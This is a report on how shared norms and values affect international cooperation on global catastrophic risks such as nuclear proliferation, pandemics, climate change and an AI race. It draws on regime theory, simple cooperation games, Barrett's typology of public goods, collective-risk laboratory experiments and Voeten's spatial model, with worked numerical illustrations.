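# Shared norms and values in international cooperation on global catastrophic risks

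## What are shared norms, and what cooperation do catastrophic risks require?

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious damage to human well-being across the world. This definition closely follows Bostrom and Ćirković's in *Global catastrophic risks*, a collection of essays on dangers that include nuclear war, biological weapons and artificial intelligence (AI). The boundary is imprecise, but an earthquake that kills 10,000 people would not count, while a pandemic that kills 10 million would, even if one region of the world escaped unharmed.

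Governments can reduce many of these risks only by working together, and no world government exists to make them do so. They rely on a patchwork of treaties and organisations that they join voluntarily. Rhodes and Kemp, in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, find clusters of rules, often of doubtful effectiveness, on nuclear, chemical and biological warfare, climate change and pandemics, but mostly gaps on asteroid impacts and catastrophic uses of AI. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who work on AI or biotechnology policy and found widespread doubt that existing arrangements were adequate.

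A common view is that cooperation on catastrophic risks rests on shared values. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) presents a "People-Centered and AI for Good" approach as the fundamental value consensus for governing AI worldwide. It also calls cooperation the most rational choice, because no country can handle global challenges alone. This second argument is based on interest and would hold even between states with no values in common. The two arguments often appear together, and separating them requires careful wording.

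### Norms, values and interests

A norm is a shared expectation about what conduct is appropriate for a given actor. The US National Intelligence Council's *US-Backed International Norms Increasingly Contested* (2021) uses nearly the same definition and adds that some international norms are binding law, typically treaties. A value is a belief about what is good or right. It is more general than a norm, and people may draw many norms from it. For example, the belief that human life deserves protection supports both a norm against bombing cities and a norm of reporting epidemics promptly. People can also reach the same norm from different values. One government may reject germ weapons because it considers them cruel, and another because it fears an outbreak among its own troops, but each can still hold the other to the norm.

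An interest is what a state wants from an outcome, whatever its reasons, so values can shape interests. But scholars of international relations often use "self-interest" more narrowly. In *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), for example, the political scientist Stephen Krasner describes a self-interested state as one that cares about its own gains, and about the conduct of others only so far as it affects those gains. He distinguishes this from the pursuit of pure power, in which a state wants to be as much stronger than its opponent as possible.

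Norms and interests can produce the same conduct. Krasner cites an example from Robert Jervis, another political scientist. The belligerents in Korea and other limited wars refrained from bombing each other's sanctuaries, as if following a rule. Jervis attributed this to short-term calculation, because the behaviour changed when interests and power did. There is better evidence of a norm when a state follows it even though breaking it would benefit the state at that moment.

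"Shared values" between states can mean three different things. The first is a common moral outlook, with similar beliefs about individual rights, religion or what gives a government its authority. The second is a set of common rules of diplomatic conduct, such as keeping treaties and leaving envoys unharmed, which states with very different moralities have accepted. Krasner observes that spies who pose as diplomats break the rules protecting envoys but do so secretly, which suggests that nobody is challenging the rules themselves. By contrast, he considers the seizure of American diplomats by groups with the Iranian government's approval an attack on the basic norm. The third meaning is only a common norm on one issue, such as not using germ weapons.

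States can share a norm on one issue without sharing a moral outlook. In the 1960s the American and Soviet governments disagreed about property, religion, elections and individual rights, and each was arming against the other. Yet in August 1967 they put forward identical drafts of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because both held that no more states should acquire the bomb. More recently, the National Intelligence Council described China and Russia as working to roll back human-rights norms, but thought the major powers would probably keep upholding norms that benefit them all.

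Norm overlap should be measured separately for each risk. It consists of the norms on that issue shared by all the states whose cooperation is needed. Two governments may have very little overlap on human rights but a good deal on nuclear weapons.

### The parts of a regime

Norms on an issue usually come with rules and procedures. Krasner defines a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which states' expectations of one another converge in a single issue area, such as trade or nuclear weapons. In his scheme, principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour in the form of rights and obligations, while rules are specific instructions to do or not do something. Decision-making procedures are the prevailing practices for making collective choices and carrying them out.

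The nuclear non-proliferation regime, which states built around the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, has all four parts:

- Its central principle is a belief about cause and effect: the more states have nuclear weapons, the greater the danger of nuclear war.
- Its norms are that states without the bomb should not acquire it, that states with it should not help them to and should negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and that all may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.
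- Among its rules, only a state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state, and the others must accept safeguards on their nuclear material from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).
- Its procedures include a conference every five years to review the treaty, and votes on the IAEA's board, which can report a breach to the United Nations Security Council.

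In Krasner's account, principles and norms define a regime, so states can change its rules and procedures without replacing it. In 1997, for example, the IAEA's board approved a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access. The protocol made the rules stricter without changing the norm against the spread of nuclear weapons. If governments came to accept that every state may arm itself as it sees fit, the nonproliferation regime would no longer exist, even if inspections continued.

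Scholars have long disagreed about whether regimes make any difference. Krasner reports that Susan Strange, a critic of the whole idea, thought such arrangements were easily upset when bargaining power or perceived national interest shifts. Oran Young, Raymond Hopkins and Donald Puchala held the opposite view, that any lasting pattern of behaviour produces norms, so regimes exist everywhere, even in rivalry between great powers. Robert Keohane and Arthur Stein took a middle position. They started from self-interested states and argued that regimes matter in one kind of situation, where states pursuing their own interests separately end up with a result that is worse for all of them. Two simple games illustrate such situations.

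### Two games with different remedies

Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing to develop a dangerous technology. In an assurance game, each state gets 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

| This state | The other state | This state's payoff, assurance game | This state's payoff, prisoner's dilemma |
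|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains itself | Restrains itself | 4 | 4 |
| Races | Restrains itself | 3 | 5 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Restrains itself | Races | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance game, a state does best to do what it expects its rival to do. If the rival shows restraint, restraint yields 4 and racing yields 3; if the rival races, racing yields 2 and restraint yields 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what the states expect of each other. If a state assigns probability *p* to its rival's restraint, its own restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds. Two states that would both prefer mutual restraint will still race if each puts the chance of the other's restraint at 60 per cent. A shared norm could help by giving each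 state reason to expect restraint from the other, without changing what either wants.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains by breaking the agreement, because racing brings a higher payoff whatever the rival does (5 against 4, or 2 against 0). Solving this enforcement problem requires changing the payoffs. If a state that races alone loses more than 1 as a result, its payoff falls below 4 and the game becomes an assurance game again. That loss might come from a trade sanction, a damaged reputation or, if norms can change what states want, officials' reluctance to break a rule they believe in. *Earth stewardship*, an article on environmental policy, describes both changed preferences and outside penalties. If every nation preferred to do its part on climate change provided that most others committed themselves too, the prisoner's dilemma would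 become a coordination problem. With the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, governments relied partly on a threat to restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

All of this assumes that states care about their own payoffs. A state that pursues only power values its own payoff minus its rival's. If both states do this, the payoffs in the assurance game become 0 for mutual restraint, 0 for mutual racing, 3 for racing alone and −3 for restraint alone, so racing is better whatever the other state does. For this reason, Krasner thought that regimes could have no relevance where states try to maximise the difference between their own gains and others'.

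Researchers disagree about which game describes a race to build dangerous AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) call a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. They accept the usual premise of those who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but conclude that this is a reason not to race. Rivals would have reason to attack such a project before it was finished, and a system able to overwhelm the great powers' armies would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it.

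*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states deciding whether to race or pause, and assigns racing a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In the model, the cooperation required depends on how bad the states believe a loss of control would be, compared with the prize for winning. If they believe it would be bad enough, both pause without needing any assurance. If they are much less worried, both race, and the temptation is strongest when they are nearly level. In between, there are conditions in which each will pause if it trusts the other, and others in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. The 15 per cent figure is an assumption drawn from surveys of experts, so the model is more useful for identifying what the outcome depends on than for predicting which outcome is likely.

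It is also possible that no dilemma exists. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player gets 2 in a round when both develop unsafely and 1 when both develop safely. If the risk of disaster is ignored, the players have no common problem to solve. Mutual safety gives the higher expected total only once the risk that builds up over the race can exceed about 13 per cent. Two states may therefore see nothing to agree about unless both believe in the danger. In Krasner's terms, they lack a shared principle, and without one there is little basis for a norm of restraint.

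### Whose effort counts

We can tell from the payoffs whether a state would want to cooperate, but not how many states need to cooperate. The economist Scott Barrett addresses that second question in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) and in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). He writes about global public goods, which are benefits that no country can keep from another and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for the rest. He sorts them by how countries' separate efforts combine to produce them.

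Disease eradication depends on the weakest effort, because a disease that survives in nature in even one country has not been eradicated. Smallpox still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in 1967. According to figures in Barrett's chapter, eradicating it took about $100 million of international money over roughly ten years and saved the world some $1.35 billion a year. Once all other countries had eliminated smallpox, the last one had a strong reason to follow, because it too could then stop vaccinating. This made eradication a coordination problem, much like the assurance game. *Rethinking malaria*, a study of disease programmes, recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union both strongly backed the campaign. Even so, it succeeded only narrowly, partly because some poor countries lacked the means to do their share.

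Reducing greenhouse gas emissions depends on the sum of countries' efforts. A tonne cut counts the same wherever it is made, and Anomaly (2009), in a *Book Review* of *Why Cooperate?*, points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter. But each country benefits from others' cuts whether or not it makes its own. Cuts in one group of countries also raise costs for industry there and can shift polluting production to countries outside the group.

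Asteroid defence depends on the single best effort, because one state with a working system to divert an asteroid protects everybody. That state's own survival would justify the expense. Agreement among many states matters least for this risk, although Anomaly adds that leaders would still rather someone else paid.

Restraint on dangerous AI most resembles the weakest-effort case. This is an inference, since Barrett did not classify it, and it depends on the premise in Roussel and colleagues' model that a loss of control threatens the developer and its rivals alike. If that premise holds, one reckless project can undo the caution of all the others, much as one infected country can undo an eradication campaign. The resemblance is limited because only states able to build such systems count. There are few of them at present, which should help, because Barrett argues that small groups supply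 public goods more easily when their members can more credibly threaten to stop cooperating with a defector.

The larger difference between eradicating smallpox and restraining AI is the temptation to hold out. The last country with smallpox gained by getting rid of it, whereas the last country to restrain its AI developers might gain a lead by refusing. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), countries benefit when others restrict dangerous capabilities but prefer to keep their own advantages. In Barrett's account, even disease eradication, which needs every country's effort, is a prisoner's dilemma if the last country does not gain by finishing the job. AI restraint may well be the same kind of problem. It is also a form of mutual restraint, or "agreeing what states ought not to do", which *Why Cooperate?* covers in a separate chapter. Research on how to make AI safe, by contrast, may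 need only a single best effort, because a published technique is open to everyone, as the polio vaccines were after their development in the United States.

Whose norms matter depends on these differences. For asteroid defence, the overlap in norms may need to include only one capable state, while for emissions it must include the large emitters. For dangerous AI, it must include every state that could build the systems in question, even those with the most to gain from refusing to cooperate.

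This report tests the claim that greater norm overlap makes cooperation on these risks more likely, deeper or cheaper. Cooperation is more likely if states reach agreements they would otherwise have missed, and deeper if they give up more than each would have given up alone. It is cheaper if they spend less on negotiating, monitoring and enforcing agreements, which economists call transaction costs. The claim does not imply that cooperation requires shared norms, let alone a shared morality. It could still be false. If Strange was right, cooperation follows power and interest, and norm overlap merely tends to accompany it.

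## How do shared principles lower the cost of reaching and keeping an agreement?

Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, gives the best-known answer, starting from premises that sceptics such as Strange could accept. He assumes that governments pursue their own interests, that no authority stands above them and that they know little about one another's intentions. He argues that such governments build regimes first, instead of simply striking a deal whenever they see one worth having, because agreements are hard to reach and keep, and common norms and rules make both easier.

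### Why self-interested states want regimes

Keohane borrowed the economist Ronald Coase's result that people whose activities harm one another can bargain their way to an efficient outcome if the law settles who is liable, everyone has perfect information and bargaining costs nothing. If world politics met those conditions, governments would not need regimes. It meets none of them, so governments miss agreements that would have benefited them all. A regime does little about liability, because no court can reliably enforce judgments against states, but it can offer an established way to negotiate and better information about the other parties.

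Setting up a regime also costs money, so it is worthwhile only if states use it often enough. Suppose a separate deal costs 3 to negotiate, the same deal inside a regime costs 1, and founding the regime costs 10. Five deals cost 15 either way, and the regime saves money from the sixth deal on. Regimes should therefore be most common where many important issues arise together and settling one affects the others. Bargaining over several issues at once also lets a government accept a loss on one in return for a gain on another. Such trades are harder across regimes, because different ministries often handle the issues and a ministry will rarely accept a loss for another's benefit.

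Poor information can prevent a deal. A government that knows less than its partner may fear a bad bargain and stay away, like a buyer who distrusts a used-car dealer. Some governments also sign with no intention of complying, or promise more than they can deliver. Regular contact between officials helps with these problems, as does a regime that covers many issues, because partners can respond to cheating on one issue by withdrawing cooperation on the others. Keohane argues that governments need to know their partners' intentions as well as their resources and official positions, which puts secretive governments at a disadvantage. Professed values are a poor substitute for this knowledge. He quotes Strange's remark that in the 1970s soft words in trade organisations coexisted with hard deeds by national governments.

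In his argument, norms work through what he calls generalised commitment, in which a government supports the regime now, at some loss to itself, and assumes that others will do the same for it later. Suppose that a government loses 2 by helping a partner through a crisis and the partner gains 5. If each government helps the other once, both end up 3 better off. A contract for this would be hard to write because nobody knows when the second crisis will come or what help it will require, but if both governments accept the norm, they can do without one.

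Mutual aid of this kind has limited use against a global catastrophe. Keohane distinguishes regimes that share losses from regimes that control behaviour, and points out that sharing losses makes little sense if a disaster would hit every member at once and equally hard. States that want to avoid such a disaster have to control the behaviour that might cause it. Controlling that behaviour requires a coalition with power over the issue and enough incentive to use it.

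The theory also explains how a regime can survive the decline of the state that built it. The post-war trade and monetary regimes did not collapse at once when American predominance eroded in the 1970s, although many scholars had argued that strong regimes depend on one dominant power. Keohane's explanation is that officials had come to rely on these regimes for information. He expected states to value a regime more if its members had absorbed norms of honesty and straightforwardness, since those norms make the information better. In the illustration above, founding a regime at a cost of 10 for only three more deals would not be worthwhile, because the total would be 13, against 9 for separate deals. But if the regime already exists, the three deals cost only 3, so its members have good reason to keep it. Keohane left open how far this could make up for the loss of a dominant power, and he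 offered the whole theory as a source of hypotheses for others to test.

Keohane assumes "a prior context of power, expectations, values, and conventions" and does not claim to derive regimes from self-interest alone, so those who think that common interests suffice cannot cite him as proof that states could manage without shared conventions. He also requires that the parties have enough common or complementary interests for an agreement to benefit every essential member. In his theory, norms make a worthwhile agreement easier to reach and keep, but they cannot make states want an agreement that has no value to them, so those who think common values are needed cannot cite him as proof either.

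### One agreement from negotiation to enforcement

A small trade agreement illustrates where shared principles save effort. In 1947, 23 governments negotiated tariff cuts in Geneva under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), one of Keohane's main examples of a regime. In those negotiations, Australia promised Chile that it would admit sodium nitrate, a fertiliser, free of duty.

The governments saved effort in the negotiation by accepting a norm of non-discrimination, under which a tariff cut offered to one member applies to all. Australia could agree on a duty with Chile and extend it to everyone else. Without the norm, each of the 253 pairs among the 23 countries might have had to bargain separately over every product, and Chile would have had to worry that Australia would later offer a rival supplier better terms.

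Monitoring took little effort because GATT members also accepted an obligation to publish their trade regulations. Chile could compare the tariff Australia charged with the tariff it had promised, and Chilean exporters had good reason to report a discrepancy. If Australia had treated its customs rules as a state secret, Chile would have had to spend its own resources to get the same information or do without it.

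Enforcement became an issue in 1949, when Australia stopped subsidising sodium nitrate but kept subsidising ammonium sulphate, a competing fertiliser. The duty on nitrate was still zero. A GATT working party found in 1950 that Australia had broken no rule, but it upheld Chile's complaint. GATT allowed a member to complain when another's action deprived it of a benefit it could reasonably have expected, even if that action was legal.

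The most GATT's members could do to punish a breach was authorise the injured party to withdraw its own concessions. Such authorisation is useful because it settles which side is in the right. If Chile had retaliated without it, other governments might have taken the retaliation for a fresh breach and responded in kind. Hadfield and Weingast argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that ordinary citizens who enforce rules without a central authority need a shared scheme for judging what deserves punishment, so that they can coordinate their punishments. The same should hold for states, which also largely lack a central authority.

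Trade is a favourable case, however, because a higher duty is visible at customs and the harm it does is small and easy to reverse. A norm of openness helps far less when a government has strong reasons to hide what it is doing, as with a biological weapons laboratory. If such a breach is discovered late, the harm may be irreversible.

### Gaps in the text

The nitrate dispute arose because the negotiators had not foreseen the change in subsidies. Economists call an agreement that doesn't cover every future case an incomplete contract, and every treaty is one because nobody can list all future cases. When an unforeseen case arises, the parties can renegotiate from the beginning or ask what the principle behind the agreement implies. Applying the principle takes less effort, but the parties can do so only if they agree on it.

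Geoffrey Garrett and Barry Weingast developed this argument using the European Community's internal market, in a chapter of *Ideas and Foreign Policy* (1993), edited by Judith Goldstein and Keohane. The Community's founding treaty banned limits on imports and "measures having equivalent effect", but did not define which national standards counted. West Germany required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 per cent alcohol, which kept out a weaker French blackcurrant liqueur, Cassis de Dijon. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled against the requirement, on the principle that a product lawfully sold in one member state should normally be allowed into the others. Governments that accepted this principle of mutual recognition no longer had to negotiate a common standard for every product, and could more easily tell when another government was cheating.

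Strong institutions backed the principle. *International cooperation and institutional choice* reports that the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty on completing the market, replaced national vetoes with majority voting on internal-market questions, and that an elaborate and powerful legal system supported the result. The case is therefore weak evidence that a shared idea alone can make agreements easier to reach and keep. In *Much Ado About Ideas*, a review of this literature, Jacobsen (1995) notes Garrett and Weingast's view that the social and institutional bases of shared beliefs explain what interests alone cannot. He also cites Krasner's contribution to the same volume, which argues that actors use ideas to promote their own interests and that ideas affect behaviour only once institutions embody them. Jacobsen accepts that ideas help to explain choices between policies, but finds no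 proof that they have any effect independent of interests.

The argument about gaps still holds, because it does not require that independence. Even if mutual recognition won only because it suited the most powerful governments, once all of them had accepted it, they could use it to decide what to do about the next disputed product. But governments may also exploit a gap. Caporaso (2007), introducing a set of articles on European treaties as incomplete contracts, describes how ambiguities combined with differing interests create pressure for change. A shared principle limits that pressure only as far as the parties agree on what it implies.

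The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the advantage and the limit of agreeing on a principle. It bans any biological agent of a type or in a quantity that has no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, instead of listing forbidden germs. This wording covers organisms that nobody could have engineered in 1972, so governments have not had to renegotiate the ban with each advance in biology. But developing a vaccine against a dangerous pathogen involves much the same laboratory work as preparing a weapon, so two governments can fully accept the principle and still disagree about whether a particular laboratory is violating it.

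### What the savings are worth

Campbell (2002), in *Ideas, Politics, and Public Policy*, complains that studies of ideas and norms often fail to specify how they affect policy. The cost argument can be made more specific by splitting a state's gain from an agreement into parts:

Net gain = *B* − *N* − *M* − *qL*

Here *B* is the benefit of the agreement, *N* the cost of negotiating it and *M* the cost of monitoring it. The last term is the chance *q* that the other side cheats undetected, multiplied by the resulting loss *L*. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

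| Agreement | *B* | *N* | *M* | *q* | *L* | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small stakes, shared norm | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 5 |
| Small stakes, no shared norm | 10 | 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 20 | −1 |
| Large stakes, no shared norm | 30 | 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 60 | 11 |
| Large stakes, no shared norm, more cheating | 30 | 3 | 4 | 0.4 | 60 | −1 |

When the stakes are small, the agreement is worth making only with the shared norm. The norm improves the result by 6, with easier negotiation, easier monitoring and less undetected cheating each contributing 2. When the benefit and the possible loss both triple, the agreement is worthwhile even without the norm, which supports the view that a large enough common interest is sufficient. But if the chance of undetected cheating then doubles to 0.4, the net gain becomes negative again.

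As the stakes grow, the costs of talks and inspections matter less relative to the chance of cheating. If *B* were 300 and *L* 600, the agreement without a shared norm would be worthwhile as long as *q* stayed below about 0.49. Lowering *N* and *M* to the values they have with a norm would raise that limit only to about 0.50. For catastrophic risks, then, a norm that lowers these costs is worth little unless it also makes hidden cheating less likely.

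Better monitoring can do that too. If the state in the last row of the table spends another 6 on inspections and this halves *q* to 0.2, its net gain rises from −1 to 5. In the small agreement without a norm, spending 6 to halve *q* would lower the net gain from −1 to −5. States that do not trust each other can therefore sometimes use inspections in place of a shared norm, provided that the stakes are high enough and the inspections work.

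Misplaced trust is also harmful. A government in the small agreement might spend only 1 on negotiation and 2 on monitoring because it believes its partner shares the norm. If the partner does not share it and *q* is really 0.4, the net gain is −1, the same as with no norm. The savings in the first row are real only if the norm affects what the partner does when nobody is watching.

### Focal points and the limits of expectations

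Even states that want the same thing can fail to get it if each is unsure what the other will do. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had arranged neither and could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Many other places and times would have worked as well, but each person expected these to occur to the other. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point.

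A shared norm can create a focal point. When several agreements would each be better than none, as with the rules for the European market, a principle that everyone already knows lets the parties settle on one without working through the rest. Simple rules make better focal points. Schelling observed that enemies in a war can recognise "no gas" as a limit more easily than "some gas", which leaves open how much, where and against whom.

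In the assurance game of the previous section, restraint is a state's better choice if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to show restraint too. A norm that raises each state's confidence in the other from 60 to 70 per cent is therefore enough to replace a race with mutual restraint, which both prefer.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so no degree of confidence that the rival will hold back is enough to secure cooperation. Greater trust makes it safer to exploit the rival's restraint. A norm that only aligns expectations therefore solves the assurance problem but not the enforcement problem.

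It can still help in combination with a penalty. Suppose that a state which races alone pays a penalty *s*, and let *p* be the chance that its rival shows restraint. Restraint is the better choice if *p* is greater than 2/(1 + *s*). With a penalty of 2, the state must again believe that this chance is above two thirds. A penalty of 3 lowers the requirement to one half, and a penalty of 5 lowers it to one third. States that trust each other less therefore need a heavier penalty. If cheats escape detection half the time, a penalty of 5 has an expected value of 2.5, and the confidence required rises from 33 to 57 per cent.

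Repeated interaction can provide the penalty for breaking an agreement. Raymond, Kelly and Hennes, in *Norm-Based Governance for Severe Collective Action Problems*, recount how the political scientist Robert Axelrod found that a simple norm of reciprocity, cooperating with those who cooperated last time, outperformed more selfish rules in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Elinor Ostrom and her collaborators later showed that real communities sustain such norms. Suppose that each state responds to any racing by racing in every later round. A state that races now gets 5 once and 2 in each later round, while a state that keeps to restraint gets 4 every round. Restraint is at least as good if the chance of another round is one third or more. Mutual racing is also stable, so states still need to expect restraint from each other, and a norm can help create that expectation.

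A norm of reciprocity helps keep an agreement only if states can retaliate after a breach. If the first state to build superintelligence gained a decisive military advantage, as many who favour a race believe, its rivals could not punish it afterwards. They would need to detect a breach early enough to respond before it succeeded, and the norm would add little without that warning.

### Experiments on avoiding a shared catastrophe

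Some dangers reduce the temptation to cheat. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives the example of a temperature threshold beyond which catastrophe follows. If a large emitter were confident that enough others would cut emissions, and its own cuts would make the difference between safety and disaster, it would want to cut too. Santos and Pacheco (2011) found a similar effect in a mathematical model. Cooperators die out in the model when there is no risk of collective loss, but when there is one, cooperation can become stable once enough players take part. A higher risk makes that level of participation easier to reach.

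Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, tested the effect of risk on groups of six people. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the experiment and added unequal wealth, describes the original rules. Each player started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept the money they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

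A player who paid an equal share of the target, €20, kept the other €20 for certain if the group succeeded. If nobody paid anything, each player could expect to keep an average of €4 at the highest risk, 90 per cent, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest. The group therefore had a clear interest in reaching the target only at 90 per cent. In line with this, about half of the groups succeeded at 90 per cent, while groups at the lower risks generally failed. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups missed the target by only a small margin. This is the worst way to fail because the players had already given up much of their money.

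The failures at 90 per cent show that a strong common interest does not guarantee cooperation, at least among people who cannot talk to each other. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) ran a similar game in Australia for *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, but let players propose a group target and make non-binding pledges. With a known threshold of $120, nine of ten groups succeeded. The comparison is only suggestive because the games were run in different laboratories, but it fits the idea that people with a common interest do better when they can form common expectations.

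Communication also helps people decide who should pay. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier game in which, for the first three rounds, the software made three poor players contribute the maximum and three rich players contribute nothing. Once the players were free to choose, they tended to continue this unfair pattern, which acted as a focal point until they could agree on another. When they could make pledges, the rich offered to make up for the poor players having less money, and far more groups avoided the catastrophe.

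All this depends on knowing where the dangerous threshold is. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that when players knew where the threshold was, fear of crossing it virtually assured collective action to avoid it, even if they were unsure how bad the consequences would be. When they were unsure where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed.

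A later experiment by the same two researchers, which Hurlstone and colleagues describe in detail, helps explain why. Ten players could each buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Each chip bought paid every player €0.05, but if the group bought too few, everyone lost €15. The group needed 150 chips in one version and a random number within a stated range in the others.

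When the range was 100 to 200, each extra chip within it reduced the chance of disaster by about one percentage point. This was worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the €0.05 payment, and €2 to the ten players together. An expensive chip cost €1, so each one benefited the group but lost its buyer money, which is a prisoner's dilemma. In the narrowest range, 145 to 155, each chip reduced the chance of disaster by about ten points and was worth €1.55 to its buyer, more than it cost. In the range of 140 to 160, it was worth €0.80 to its buyer, less than it cost.

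The players behaved much as this calculation implies. Eight of ten groups avoided disaster when they knew the threshold, four of ten did with the narrowest range, and none did with a wider range.

Hurlstone and colleagues then tested whether a warning halfway through the game could help groups that had begun with a very uncertain threshold. Judged against a threshold of $120, three of ten groups succeeded without a warning, four of ten with a vague warning, and seven of ten with a precise one. With so few groups, the improvement from a precise warning could be due to chance.

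If these results carry over to AI, governments that agree about the danger may still each see too little reason to stop at any given point, because nobody knows how capable a system would have to be before its developers lost control of it. Research that narrowed that uncertainty could then do more for cooperation than another declaration of common values.

It is uncertain how far these experimental results apply to governments. Researchers can isolate a cause by changing one feature of a game and holding the rest constant. But the players risked only tens of euros or dollars, and in the repeated games they could see what the others had contributed, whereas most governments have less information about a rival's weapons programme. Milinski himself told Inter Press Service, a news agency, that cooperation declines as groups get larger and that real climate negotiations are much more complicated.

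Negotiators also act for other people. In one of the three versions of the experiment in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), representatives made the contributions for groups of students, who could re-elect them or vote them out. The students tended to elect representatives who held back contributions and left others to make up the difference. A government may likewise face pressure at home to bargain harder than its own norms would suggest.

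These experiments varied the risk, the threshold, the distribution of wealth and the chance to communicate, but not how much the players' norms overlapped. This is their main limitation as evidence for the claim about norms. The results therefore help identify when common expectations could be enough, but they do not measure how much easier cooperation becomes when states share more norms.

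## How far apart can states' values be before agreement fails?

None of these experiments varied how far apart the players' values were, but a simple model can. The political scientist Erik Voeten presents one in *A Spatial Modeling Framework*, chapter 4 of his book *Ideology and International Institutions* (2021). He wanted a tool as simple as the prisoner's dilemma that could also cover more than two states and disputes over who gains most from an agreement.

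### Two states on a line

Voeten gives each state an ideal point, the policy it would choose if it considered only its own preferences. Suppose two governments are setting safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. On a scale of strictness from 0 to 1, one government prefers 0 and the other prefers 1. The distance between them may reflect different values, but it may also come from differences in wealth or in how dangerous each government thinks the work is.

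A state loses by moving away from its ideal point. It also loses if the other state's policy differs from its own, perhaps because the difference gets in the way of joint research. Its payoff is:

U = −|θ − p| − w·|p − p′|

θ is the state's ideal point, *p* its own policy, *p*′ the other state's policy and *w* how much the other's policy matters to it. Payoffs measure losses, so the best possible payoff is 0. The table gives each state's payoff if both keep their own policies and if both meet halfway, at 0.5. The last column gives the payoff of a state that returns to its ideal point while the other stays at 0.5.

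| *w* | Both keep their own policies | Both meet halfway | This state cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 1.2 | −1.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

When *w* is 0.3, the states have no reason to agree on common rules. Each loses 0.3 from the difference between their rules but would lose 0.5 by removing it. More trust or better inspections would not change this.

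When *w* is 0.8, both states prefer meeting halfway to no deal, but each can gain by cheating, which leaves the other with a payoff of −0.9. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement needs enforcement. The states may also argue over its terms, because any common policy between 0.2 and 0.8 is better for both than no deal.

When *w* is 1.2, neither state gains by cheating, and they disagree only about which common policy to adopt. Any common policy from 0 to 1 is stable once both have adopted it. Suppose an international organisation has already settled on 0.2. The state with its ideal point at 1 loses 0.8 by conforming and would lose 0.96 by going its own way, so it conforms, although it would have much preferred a stricter rule. Voeten emphasises that institutions, while helping states reach agreements that benefit them all, also shift policy in a direction that suits some members better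 than others.

In this version, meeting halfway is better for both states than having no deal whenever *w* is above one half, however far apart their ideal points are. If the distance is *d*, each state loses *wd* without a deal and *d*/2 by meeting halfway. With *w* at 0.8, states that are 1 apart each gain 0.3 from an agreement, and states that are 2 apart each gain 0.6. The gain is larger when states disagree more because the agreement removes a larger difference.

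The formula suits product standards better than catastrophic risks. With *w* at 1.2, a state that wants strict laboratory rules would rather copy its neighbour's lax ones than keep its own, since copying means a loss of 1 and the difference means a loss of 1.2. But copying lax rules does not make the neighbour's laboratories safer. If the danger comes from lax rules themselves, only the stricter state suffers from the difference, and the laxer state has no reason of its own to move. Moving halfway would give the laxer state a loss of 0.5 and reduce the stricter state's loss by 0.6, so a deal is possible if the stricter state pays between 0.5 and 0.6 in compensation. With *w* at 0.8, the same move reduces the stricter state's loss by only 0.4, so no payment would satisfy both.

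### When large concessions cost more than small ones

Voeten's formula also treats the last concession as no more painful than the first. In practice, a government may readily ask its laboratories to keep better records but resist letting foreign inspectors into them. The following extension, which is this report's own and not Voeten's, makes each further concession more costly by squaring the first term:

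U = −(θ − p)² − w·|p − p′|

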